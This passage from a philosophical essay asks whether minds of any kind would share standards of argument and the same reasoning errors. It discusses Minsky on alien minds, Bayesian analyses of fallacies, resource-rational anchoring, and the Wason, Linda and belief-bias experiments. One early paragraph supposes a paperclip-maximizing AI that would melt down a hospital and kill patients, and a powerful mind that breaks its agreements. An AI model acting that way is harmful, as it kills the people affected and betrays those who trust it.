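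This restores much of what Yudkowsky's argument removed, but it doesn't supply an argument that persuades every mind in the class. A mind's survival depends on its overall record, so it can survive some failures of reasoning. A creature that rejected one theorem about prime numbers, whatever the proof, would live as long as its neighbours. Some exceptions are even useful. A person whose job or friendships depend on a belief may do better by refusing to follow the argument against it, and plenty of people who do this are competent at everything else. So at most, we can expect nearly all functioning minds to accept certain kinds of argument when they can follow them and have something to lose by getting the answer wrong.

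### Whether the reply reaches values

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who hope that any sufficiently advanced AI will discover the true morality and act on it. They could answer that they meant an AI designed to reason well, not one picked at random from all possible minds, and that a mind that reasons well responds to good arguments.

That answer works for facts, but values are harder. A mind needs a way to predict what its actions will lead to, but the same method of prediction can serve any goal. A standard imaginary example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. You could convince it that melting down a hospital for the steel would kill the patients, but it would carry on unless their deaths meant fewer paperclips. Unlike the creature on the thin ice, which wanted to live, the AI hasn't failed by its own standards, so being good at prediction gives it no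 reason to change.

A better case for agreement about values starts from the circumstances minds live in. Minds that live together, can hurt and help one another and have to share limited resources will probably find some rules worth having, such as keeping agreements. "If you break your word, nobody will trade with you" could persuade minds with very different goals. But it would persuade only minds that need to trade. A mind powerful enough to take what it wants could accept every step of the argument and still break its word.

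The fact that some minds can't be persuaded doesn't make morality arbitrary, just as the Tortoise's refusal doesn't make geometry a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky himself says that neither validity nor worth can depend on persuading every possible mind. A moral claim could therefore be true even if it never moves the paperclip maker, though showing that it is true would take a separate argument.

Differences in values can end a discussion between humans too. In 1962 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to Oswald Mosley, the founder of the British Union of Fascists, that "nothing fruitful or sincere" could come of any association between them. Russell said he didn't object to Mosley's general points, but he called Mosley's "ethos" and emotional world alien. Fost opens with this letter in arguing that people reason so differently that we could sort them into psychological species, but it seems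 to be better evidence of a clash of values than of two ways of reasoning.

### What aliens might find convincing

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gives the most detailed argument that alien minds would resemble ours. He thinks we could converse with intelligent aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and because some ideas are so much simpler than their alternatives that any evolving mind will come across them first.

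His evidence for the second claim is an experiment with Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer, each defined by a finite set of rules. With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky began listing all possible machines, starting with the smallest, and looked at what they did. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over, which is a form of counting. Minsky infers that a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary counting long before any alternative.

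He adds that arithmetic has no close alternatives. If 139 and 145 are the same number, their difference, 6, has to be zero, and then 4 + 5 is 3. A shepherd couldn't keep track of his sheep with this system. If you leave out the number 4 instead, you have to call 2 + 2 something else, say 5, and adjust the other numbers to match, which only renames them.

The experiment is suggestive, but its result may depend on the notation. Which machines come first on the list depends on how one writes the rules, and Minsky used a format that a human, Alan Turing, had invented. Evolution also builds on whatever already works, rather than going through mechanisms in order of size. The sheep argument seems stronger, because anyone who has to keep track of separate objects has a use for ordinary arithmetic, however they arrived at it. Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". He expects them to apply best to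 the early stages of a mind's evolution, and to fail for complicated ideas, which have many workable variations.

Minsky thinks that aliens would also divide the world into objects and causes. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion, so a mind that didn't group them into something like objects would never see the same thing twice and couldn't learn. A mind that wants to control its surroundings also has to look for causes. Minsky suggests that humans do this compulsively, inventing a cause when they can't find one, and that this is why we say "it" will rain. If he's right that aliens would have the same habit, they might find *post hoc* arguments as tempting as we do. The novelist R. Scott Bakker suggests something related about philosophy, that aliens whose brains evolved under constraints like ours would be baffled by their own minds in many of the ways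 we are. On both views, evolution could lead separate species to some of the same errors as well as the same truths.

Anyone who starts with a list of the parts of human reasoning risks finding human reasoning everywhere. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú proposes an "alien epistemology" that doesn't take human rationality as the standard for other kinds of knower. Minsky has an imaginary critic ask whether aliens might perceive whole scenes without dividing them into things. He answers that learning would then take far too many resources. This is a good answer for creatures with small brains and changing surroundings, but it's less clear that it holds for a mind with a vast memory, or one that lives somewhere with few separate objects.

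Some arguments seem to work even when the speaker and listener have very little in common. You could show an alien that 8,633 isn't a prime number by giving it 89 and 97 and letting it multiply them. If it could see the sky and keep time, a correct prediction of an eclipse would give it a reason to take your astronomy seriously. Longer proofs require more common ground, since the alien has to accept each kind of step. An alien intuitionist, like a human one, would reject some proofs that most mathematicians accept.

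Other appeals, such as Locke's appeal to modesty, work only on listeners with a particular social life. "Everyone else believes it" is unlikely to embarrass a member of a solitary species, though it might still count as evidence if the others were well informed. A gesture of goodwill can also be mistaken for a challenge. In Language Log's *Alien Encounter at Penn*, an imaginary first meeting, an alien offers not to compete, and a human, Victor, copies its posture and pink colour. Among these aliens, a willing partner would pull in its limbs and turn pale blue or green, and only a rival copies the speaker, so the alien sprays Victor with liquid waste. It could still come to believe what Victor says about the weather if it kept a record of how often he was right.

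## Which errors any limited reasoner would make, according to formal models

"Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a stock example of the argument from ignorance, which has been on lists of fallacies since Locke. "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" also argues from a lack of evidence, but people accept it whenever they take a pill. A mind that rejected every argument of this kind couldn't conclude that it was out of milk after seeing none in the fridge. Because such reasoning is often good, some of the listed fallacies may not need to be explained by human brains or by any reasoner's limits.

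### When finding nothing is good evidence

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, use Bayes' theorem to tell the good cases from the bad ones. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of being toxic. A test detects 90% of toxic drugs (this is its sensitivity) and wrongly raises the alarm for 10% of safe ones. It finds nothing. A safe drug had a 0.9 chance of passing and a toxic drug a 0.1 chance, so

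P(safe given that the test found nothing) = (0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 ÷ 0.66

or about 95%. If the test had detected only 20% of toxic drugs, a toxic drug would have had a 0.8 chance of passing, and the answer would be 0.63 ÷ 0.87, or about 72%. The drug was 70% likely to be safe before anyone tested it, so the poor test has added almost nothing. As with the wet streets, the argument has the same wording in both cases. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, accordingly call the textbook examples weak rather than unsound.

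The theorem may also explain why people distrust negative evidence. Many clinical and psychological tests miss real cases more often than they raise false alarms. For example, a test might detect 70% of toxic drugs and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe before the test, a positive result makes it 93% likely to be toxic, while a negative result makes it only 76% likely to be safe.

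The ghost argument also infers existence from a lack of *disproof*, and even this odd kind of inference can be reasonable. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the example of asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that he hasn't said he isn't. This is no evidence if nobody has replied yet, but it settles the matter if everyone has. Suppose Smith comes to half of these picnics and is as likely to have replied as anyone else. If half the staff have replied, the chance that he is coming rises from 50% to 67%. If nine in ten have replied, it rises to 91%. Nobody is in a position to prove that there are no ghosts, so the lack of a proof is no evidence that they exist, just as Smith's silence is no evidence before anyone has replied.

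Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people's judgments of how convincing an argument is follow the theorem. They had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced one of the characters should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and arguments from unreliable ones 3.21. Positive evidence was rated slightly higher than negative evidence (4.53 against 4.27), as were arguments whose conclusion the character already leaned towards, compared with those where the character leaned against it (4.47 against 4.32). The theorem predicts the direction of all three differences. But the dialogues gave no probabilities, so the ratings can't show whether people were convinced by the right amount.

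The same approach applies to other fallacies. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid, which made circular arguments hard to fit under Hamblin's definition of a fallacy. Hahn and Oaksford measure an argument's force by how much it changes the listener's belief, and this one doesn't change it at all. For slippery slope arguments, they consider how good or bad the outcome would be as well as how probable it is. "Legalizing cannabis will lead to an increase in heroin consumption" is a stronger argument against legalization than the same sentence about reggae, even if both outcomes are equally likely, because people mind heroin more. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford describe the classical fallacies in general as forms of argument whose strength depends on their content. Researchers have since applied Bayes' theorem to ordinary schemes of argument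 too. The informal logic literature lists more than 60 of these schemes, according to *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023).

Douglas Walton and others object that people rarely know the probabilities. Hahn and Oaksford reply that rough estimates are often enough, and that people can vary them to see whether the conclusion changes. In the example of the better test, if the chance of toxicity is anywhere from 20% to 40% and the sensitivity is anywhere from 80% to 95%, the drug is still between 87% and 99% likely to be safe.

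This answers the complaint about precision. A harder objection is that the theorem can be used to grade an argument only after someone has supplied the probabilities. A believer who thinks scientists would surely have disproved ghosts by now if there were none will find the lack of disproof convincing, and will have applied the theorem as correctly as the listener who took every "heads" to mean tails. Hahn and Oaksford accept that an argument can be a fallacy for one person and not for another, but they point out that listeners who differ only in their prior beliefs about the conclusion will still agree on which arguments are stronger. In the drug example, everyone who accepts the two tests' error rates will prefer the more sensitive test, however safe they thought the drug was. But the believer and the sceptic also disagree about how likely scientists would be to have disproved ghosts if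 there were none. The Bayesian analysis shows that a form of argument isn't always bad, but it doesn't show that the people who use it reason well.

### Problems too large to solve exactly

Choosing different probabilities can't fix a set of beliefs that can't all be true. One way to avoid holding such a set is to check each new belief against all the old ones. But as we saw with truth tables, a complete check of a hundred independent sentences could take trillions of years, and each additional sentence doubles the work. A mind a million times faster than another could check only about twenty more sentences in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

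Nobody has proved that there is no quick way to check every set of sentences. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, because it would also give quick solutions to thousands of other problems, in scheduling and packing for example, for which nobody has yet found a quick method.

Exact Bayesian reasoning is at least as hard as checking consistency. Thirty symptoms and diseases, each present or absent, can occur in 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and a complete set of beliefs gives each combination a probability. One can store far fewer numbers if most of the symptoms have nothing to do with each other, but calculating answers from them can still be hard. Suppose we have a set of sentences built out of simple ones, and we toss a coin for each simple sentence to decide whether it is true. The probability that the whole set comes out true is above zero exactly when the set is consistent.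 So a method that always calculated such probabilities quickly would also check consistency quickly. An approximate method that guaranteed an answer within, say, a factor of two would be no easier to find, since it would still have to distinguish zero from any positive probability.

These results cover the worst cases. Many everyday problems are much easier, but some are very large. According to *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017), a person who reasoned exactly through one complex everyday situation with hundreds of variables might die before reaching a conclusion.

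A limited reasoner could avoid error by declining to answer. But a creature that hears something moving in the grass has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. A mind that must act realistically has to use a method that is quick and sometimes wrong, and it would still count as a mind on Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality. From this alone we can't predict which mistakes it will make, because two minds that can't check everything may check different things.

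### When to stop thinking

A limited reasoner can spend its time well or badly. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths propose to explain human thinking by asking what the best use of limited time and mental effort would be. Each method of reaching an answer has a value:

value of a method = expected value of its answer − expected cost of running it

Of the methods the brain can run, the best is the one with the highest value. People don't have to work out which one that is, since evolution and learning may already have found a good rule. To apply the idea, a researcher describes the problem, makes assumptions about which mental steps are available and what resources each one uses, and derives the best method. The researcher then compares this method with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

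Anchoring is the best-developed example. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number (the anchor), adjust it in the right direction and stop too soon.

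Whether a reasoner stops adjusting too soon depends on how much effort each adjustment takes. Suppose the first guess is off by 100, each step of thinking halves the error, and the effort of each step counts as much as an error of 5.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 15 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 20 | 26.25 |
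| 5 | 3.125 | 25 | 28.125 |

The best policy is to stop after four steps, because a fifth would reduce the error by about 3 but add a penalty of 5. The remaining error of 6.25 is always on the side of the first guess, so the reasoner is biased, but it couldn't do better overall by thinking longer. If the penalty were only 1 per step, it should take six steps and end up about 1.6 away from the truth. A smaller penalty reduces the bias, but some bias remains as long as there is any penalty for thinking.

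Lieder's model works in much the same way, except that the steps are partly random. The mind proposes a small change to its current estimate and accepts it if the new value is more plausible, and sometimes even if it isn't. After enough steps the starting point would no longer matter, but the best number of steps is usually much smaller. People who don't know how far off their first guess is will tend to end up with a larger error when that guess is worse. With the halving rule, four steps reduce an error of 200 to 12.5. Experiments had already found that estimates are further off when the anchor is further from the truth, and that people adjust less when they are drunk, distracted or in a hurry.

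Any method that improves an answer in steps, with each step helping less than the one before, gives its user a reason to stop early, even if the steps aren't random. Lieder points out that many methods in statistics and machine learning have this property, including gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

Similar reasoning may explain a habit called probability matching. If a light turns red 70% of the time and green 30%, the best policy is to guess red every time, which is right 70% of the time. People and other animals often guess red on about 70% of trials instead, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who imagines the next outcome once and guesses it will behave this way. Lieder and Griffiths cite a calculation that imagining one outcome is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. When more is at stake, imagining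 more outcomes is worth the time, and people do move towards always choosing the likelier option as the rewards increase.

Ignoring relevant information can also be the best policy, because almost anything might bear on a question and considering all of it would take too long. According to another analysis that Lieder and Griffiths describe, it is often best to ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables. A reasoner who did this would sometimes miss a real cause and look careless to anyone who knew about it.

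### Choosing the cheaper mistake

Even a reasoner with free time to think can do well to be wrong more often than necessary. An animal hears a rustle that may or may not be a predator. Running away from nothing costs it a little feeding time, call it 1, while staying put when there is a predator costs 100. If the probability of a predator is p, running away is better when

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose that two rustles in a hundred are predators. An animal that always runs is wrong 98 times and pays 98. An animal that never runs is wrong only twice and pays 200. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle use this idea, which they call error management, to explain a range of human biases as leanings towards the cheaper of two mistakes.

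The calculation is about which action to take, and it doesn't require a false belief. An animal could put the chance of a predator at 2% and still run, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Deriving a biased belief from the calculation requires a further assumption about how the mind works, for example that it can't act on a danger without believing the danger is real. A mind that kept its estimates separate from its decisions could be just as cautious without believing anything false. The tendency to see a threat or a cause where there is none may therefore be less common among possible minds than the caution it produces.

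The size and direction of the caution also depend on the animal's body. If a shell reduced the harm of staying put from 100 to 2, the animal should run only when a predator was more than 33% likely.

In models by the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston, an animal that gathers food at the best possible rate can break two standard rules of rational choice. One is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other is that adding a third option shouldn't reverse a preference between the first two. These apparent mistakes arise because the options available now can carry information about what the animal will find later.

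An invented example shows how the second rule can fail. A bird can eat a beetle worth 10 units of energy, which takes five minutes, or a grub worth 4, which takes one minute. To compare them, it should subtract the energy it could have gathered elsewhere in that time. In a poor patch of woodland, where it could gather 1 unit a minute, the beetle is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the grub 4 − 1 = 3, so it should eat the beetle. In a rich patch, where it could gather 2 units a minute, the beetle is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and the grub 4 − 2 = 2, so it should eat the grub. A sour berry that is never worth eating grows only in rich patches. If an experimenter offers the bird a beetle and a grub, it will take the beetle. If the experimenter adds a berry, the bird will take the grub, because the berry is a sign of a rich patch. This is the best choice in the wild, but it looks senseless in a laboratory, where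 the berry has no connection with the next meal.

The bird's rule works well on average in the environment where it evolved, but the experiment tests it in a different one. Many supposed errors in humans could have the same explanation. Lieder and Griffiths mention similar analyses of confirmation bias and the gambler's fallacy, in which the errors come mostly from the difference between the laboratory task and people's usual surroundings.

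### Whether any behaviour can be made to look optimal

These explanations can be too easy to produce. In the halving example, stopping after two steps is best if each step carries a penalty of 20, and stopping after six is best if the penalty is 1. For any number of steps, some penalty makes it the best number. If a researcher watches someone stop and then works out the penalty that would justify it, the choice will look rational wherever the person stops. Likewise, any amount of running from predators makes sense if being eaten is bad enough.

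Lieder's model is open to this objection. He estimated the penalty for taking time and the size of the steps from each experiment's results. In a well-known experiment, people's answers kept about 48% of the distance between a low and a high anchor, and the fitted model gave 53%. The agreement isn't trivial, because the same two values had to fit 15 questions, and the model also did moderately well at predicting which of them would show the most anchoring (a correlation of 0.62). But a good fit for the average is weak evidence that people stopped adjusting at the best moment.

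In a reply to their critics, Lieder and Griffiths concede that successful models of this kind can't prove that people use their resources rationally. They describe the assumption that people do as a tool for finding hypotheses. They also grant that researchers may publish successes and leave failures unpublished, although they have seen no sign of this. Some of their other replies make the theory harder to test. For example, when critics listed human memory failures, they suggested that our memory may suit the environments in which we evolved rather than the modern one. This may well be true, but it lets researchers choose the environment after the fact, as well as the costs.

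A fairer test sets the penalties for time and error beforehand. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and Huys had people predict when a passenger would get on a bus, given the timetable, the passenger's arrival time at the stop and ten earlier departures. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, but in some rounds people lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. For the 24 people left after exclusions, the researchers estimated how much of the distance from a starting guess to the correct answer they covered. The time penalty reduced this from 50.7% to 31.0%, and the error penalty raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. In a second experiment, where the researchers supplied the starting guess, both penalties had effects in the same directions as before.

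People do trade accuracy for time when the penalties change, as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that they find the best trade. When only time was penalized, they would have earned the most by clicking anywhere at once, yet they still covered 19.6% of the distance, perhaps because they wanted to be right. When only errors were penalized, they covered just 57.8%. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because the program picked the actual departure time at random and nobody could have predicted it exactly. The rest might come from boredom or from wanting to get on with the day, but nobody specified those factors in advance.

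Rewards have mixed effects on anchoring. If people stop early to save effort, paying them for accuracy should make them adjust further from the anchor. It does when they come up with the anchor themselves, but it usually hasn't helped when the experimenter provides it. Lieder's explanation is that people know less about the questions that come with an anchor, so each extra step achieves less. One experiment gives this some support, since payment helped once people knew whether the answer was above or below the anchor.

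The theory can also show that people fall short of the best policy. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple visual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence than the best policy would. In a planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time. Results like these are more informative than showing again that some demand on time or effort would justify what people did, because they compare people with a policy that the researchers derived independently.

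### Which errors to expect in other minds

Any mind with finite time and many beliefs will hold some that contradict each other without noticing, whatever it is made of. Only a mind with very few or very simple beliefs could avoid this. How a mind's memory is organized affects which beliefs it compares, and therefore which contradictions it misses. A person who thinks about religion and money separately may miss different contradictions from a machine that searches everything it knows for matching words.

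To predict anchoring, a model must assume that a mind is limited and that it improves a rough answer step by step. Tversky and Kahneman found that people who estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 in a hurry sometimes anchor on the product of the first four numbers, which is 24, far below the full product of 40,320. A pocket calculator is also limited, but it can do the seven multiplications almost instantly, so it doesn't need a first guess. Every limited mind will have some questions it can't answer directly, though they may not be the ones that humans find hard. If it answers them by adjusting a first guess, its answers should lean towards that guess.

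The model also doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder suggests that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 probably has a reason for mentioning 65, so the number is a clue. Treating it as a clue is sensible when most speakers are helpful. A solitary species might adjust too little from its own first guesses, as we do, but not be influenced by the number on the wheel.

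Any mind adapted to one set of surroundings can make mistakes in another, but which mistakes it makes depends on the surroundings it adapted to. Lieder and Griffiths think human memory works well for finding one's way and dealing with other people, at the expense of tasks like remembering ten-digit numbers. A machine built to store ten-digit numbers would have no trouble with that task, but might fail to keep track of who had quarrelled with whom.

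## How far people share the same errors

Most of what psychologists know about human reasoning comes from studies of university students, so the errors they have found may not be common to all humans. Some may not be errors at all, because a participant who seems to reason badly may be giving a sensible answer to a question the experimenter didn't mean to ask. Critics have raised both doubts about three famous results.

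### Four cards

The English psychologist Peter Wason showed students four cards with A, K, 4 and 7 facing up. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. He claimed that any card with a vowel had an even number on the other side, and asked which cards they had to turn over to check. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't need checking because the rule allows any letter behind it. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students got this right. Another 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A.

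Students who choose the 4 may be affirming the consequent, assuming that an even number must have a vowel behind it. Or they may read "if" as "if and only if", but then they should turn over all four cards, which few people do. Wason tried explaining, with examples, that the rule didn't hold in reverse. Very few people got the whole answer right even then, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

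In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) pooled 228 experiments and compared abstract rules like Wason's with everyday rules, such as those about destinations and means of transport, and with deontic rules, which are about what people may or must do ("anyone drinking beer must be over 19"). The table gives the percentage of each of four standard selections for a rule of the form "if P then Q".

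| Kind of rule | P only | P and Q | P, Q and not-Q | P and not-Q (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Deontic | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

These figures leave out everyone who made some other selection. In one abstract experiment with 351 people, about four in ten did, so the real success rate with abstract rules is probably well below 19%.

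People do much better with deontic rules, but the task also changes from finding out whether a rule is true to finding out who might be breaking it. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two evolutionary psychologists, think humans have evolved a mental mechanism specifically for catching cheats. Gander (2002) describes their best evidence in *Adapted Arguments*. Cosmides and Tooby made up a tribe with the rule "if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face". One group of people read that the tattoo meant a man was married, and that married men happened to live where cassava grew. The other group read that cassava was a delicacy reserved for men with tattoos. The second group found the possible rule-breakers about three times as often, although both groups had the same rule and the same cards. People were no better than usual, though, at picking out anyone who had met the requirement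 but not taken the benefit.

The tribe was imaginary, so familiarity can't explain the difference. But the delicacy story also gives an untattooed man a motive to sneak some cassava, so readers know whom to suspect. The finding about people who meet the requirement without taking the benefit is better evidence for a special sensitivity to cheating. It doesn't show that the sensitivity is inborn, since most people have been cheated, and told off for cheating, before they take part in an experiment. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a species that never traded would find the rule about beer as hard as the rule about vowels.

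Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing the 4 isn't a mistake if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world. Suppose 1,000 guests went to a wedding, 20 of them ate oysters and 50 fell ill. You want to know whether everyone who ate the oysters fell ill or the oysters had nothing to do with it. If the oysters were to blame, 20 of the 50 ill guests ate them, or 40%. If they were harmless, you would expect only one of the 50 to have eaten them, or 2%. So it's well worth asking an ill guest, which is like turning over the 4. Asking a well guest is like turning over the 7. Even if the oysters were harmless, only 19 of the 950 well guests would have eaten them, so you would nearly always hear "no" and learn almost nothing.

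The best person to ask is an oyster eater, followed by an ill guest, then a well guest, and last someone who didn't eat the oysters. Card choices follow the same order. In the experiment with 351 people, 69% turned over the P card, 49% the Q card, 26% the not-Q card and 19% the not-P card. Later experiments varied how common the items were, and the results generally fit the theory. But Wason's question was about four particular cards, and for those only A and 7 can settle it. Oaksford and Chater's account best explains why a good habit leads to errors when there are no other cases to sample. It also doesn't predict how often people choose each *combination* of cards, which is why Ragni and colleagues set it aside. They count 15 theories of the task and call that number embarrassing for cognitive science.

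### Linda and the meaning of "probable"

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported the Linda result and their "increasingly desperate" attempts to get rid of it. Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% said that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, so the researchers had other students rate the likelihood of each statement separately, and 82% rated "feminist bank teller" higher. When the researchers changed "bank teller" to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still did.

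They also gave 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda is more likely to be a bank teller. The other was that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, so she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. The second argument is bad, but 65% preferred it. This tests a fallacy more directly than most experiments do, because the students had the good argument in front of them.

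Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by *representativeness*, meaning that people judge how well the description fits a stereotype instead of working out a probability. Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller. When the researchers described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the probability rule.

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational. He thought our norms of reasoning have no better foundation than the considered intuitions of ordinary people, so ordinary people can't be systematically wrong about them. But in the case of Linda, considered intuitions seem to support the conjunction rule that people broke, since those who thought about the problem again tended to side with the rule. Tversky and Kahneman note that the rule also holds in several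 unorthodox systems of probability, including one that Cohen devised. In a similar test, internists ranked the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. When the researchers confronted another 24 physicians with their own answers, the physicians didn't defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

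The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects more specifically that "probable" in ordinary speech can mean plausible, believable or well supported by the evidence. Listeners also assume that the experimenter described Linda for a reason, but the description is irrelevant if the question is purely mathematical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then had them explain the word "probability" as if to someone who spoke little German. Fifteen broke the rule, and 12 of those gave no mathematical meaning. The sample is small, and because the students explained the word after answering, some may have been describing what they had just done.

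Some of the 1983 tests avoid the word "probable". When students had to choose which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the conjunction. In another test, a die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could win $25 if a sequence they picked came up within 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. Of those playing for real money, 65% chose the longer one. The ambiguity of "probable" may explain why fewer people make the error when they bet on Linda, but it can't explain why more than half still make it.

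Ralph Hertwig also suspected that the word "and" misled people. "We invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both, so "bank tellers and feminists" might cover everyone who is either. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments that he and Kahneman designed together to settle this, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Separate groups estimated how many out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or bank tellers and feminists. Hertwig thought that the wording "bank tellers and *are* feminists" would remove the ambiguity, and with it the error. It did in the experiment that had no other categories to judge, where the average estimates were 21.4 for bank tellers, 30.4 with "and" and 21.8 with "and are". In the other two experiments, which included other categories, both wordings raised the estimate.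 Hertwig and Kahneman continued to disagree about what the results meant.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the version that had favoured Hertwig with 1,032 Americans, about 258 per group compared with an average of 96 in the original. The estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the conjunction worded with "and", and 19.6 for the conjunction worded with "and are". These results count against the ambiguity theory. But the effect didn't appear for James, a character with bohemian parents who might be a Republican, an artist or both. People estimated 18.4 Republicans in 100 and about 15 Republican artists. An explanation based on representativeness has to account for why one stereotype produces the error and the other doesn't.

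Asking for numbers of people does reduce the error when the *same* person judges both categories. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that the error then disappeared, and Kahneman agrees that it becomes much rarer, because people are likely to notice that one group contains the other. Boudry and colleagues were therefore partly right that tighter wording makes the error go away. People who can see the rule when the two groups are side by side have the concept, but they fail to use it when a strong resemblance distracts them.

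### Conclusions people already believe

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. A person can judge whether the conclusion follows without knowing whether it is true. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested how people reason when the two judgements conflict. The arguments below show the four possible combinations of these judgements. The acceptance figures for each type of argument come from Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015).

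| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. (believable) | Yes | 92% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. (believable) | No | 92% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. (unbelievable) | Yes | 46% |
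| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. (unbelievable) | No | 8% |

The second argument fails because its premises would still be true if cigarettes were the only addictive things. Hardly anyone noticed such faults when they believed the conclusion. People who didn't believe it were much better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, although they still rejected over half of the valid ones. A later paper, *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, reports the same conflict, with 99% correct answers when belief and logic agreed and 55% when they didn't.

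Outside the laboratory, rejecting an argument because its conclusion is absurd is often good reasoning, since an argument with a false conclusion must be invalid or have a false premise. Someone who knows that cigarettes are addictive can be sure that something is wrong with the third argument without finding out what, and may have answered whether anything was wrong with it rather than whether it was valid. Checking the logic only when a conclusion looks wrong also saves effort, but people who do this can miss a bad argument for a true conclusion and may then trust the same kind of argument elsewhere.

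Psychologists also disagree about whether believing a conclusion makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or just readier to call an argument valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier analysis by Dube and colleagues, which suggested that the apparent loss of ability could be an artefact of the usual statistics. Those methods treat a rise from 50% to 60% as equal to one from 89% to 99%, though the two may not reflect equal changes in what people can detect. If Dube's group is right, a believable conclusion makes an argument seem better than it is, but doesn't make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

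### Who makes the mistakes

In 2010 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues criticised psychologists for making claims about all humans after studying people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Researchers tested the Linda problem on people from such societies too, mostly students in California, Ohio, British Columbia and Munich, plus Americans recruited online. Kahneman and Tversky's findings about choices between gambles, known as prospect theory, have mostly held up when researchers repeated the questions in many countries. Those findings are therefore less likely to have a local origin, though people in all those countries also have limited time and memory, and most have been to school.

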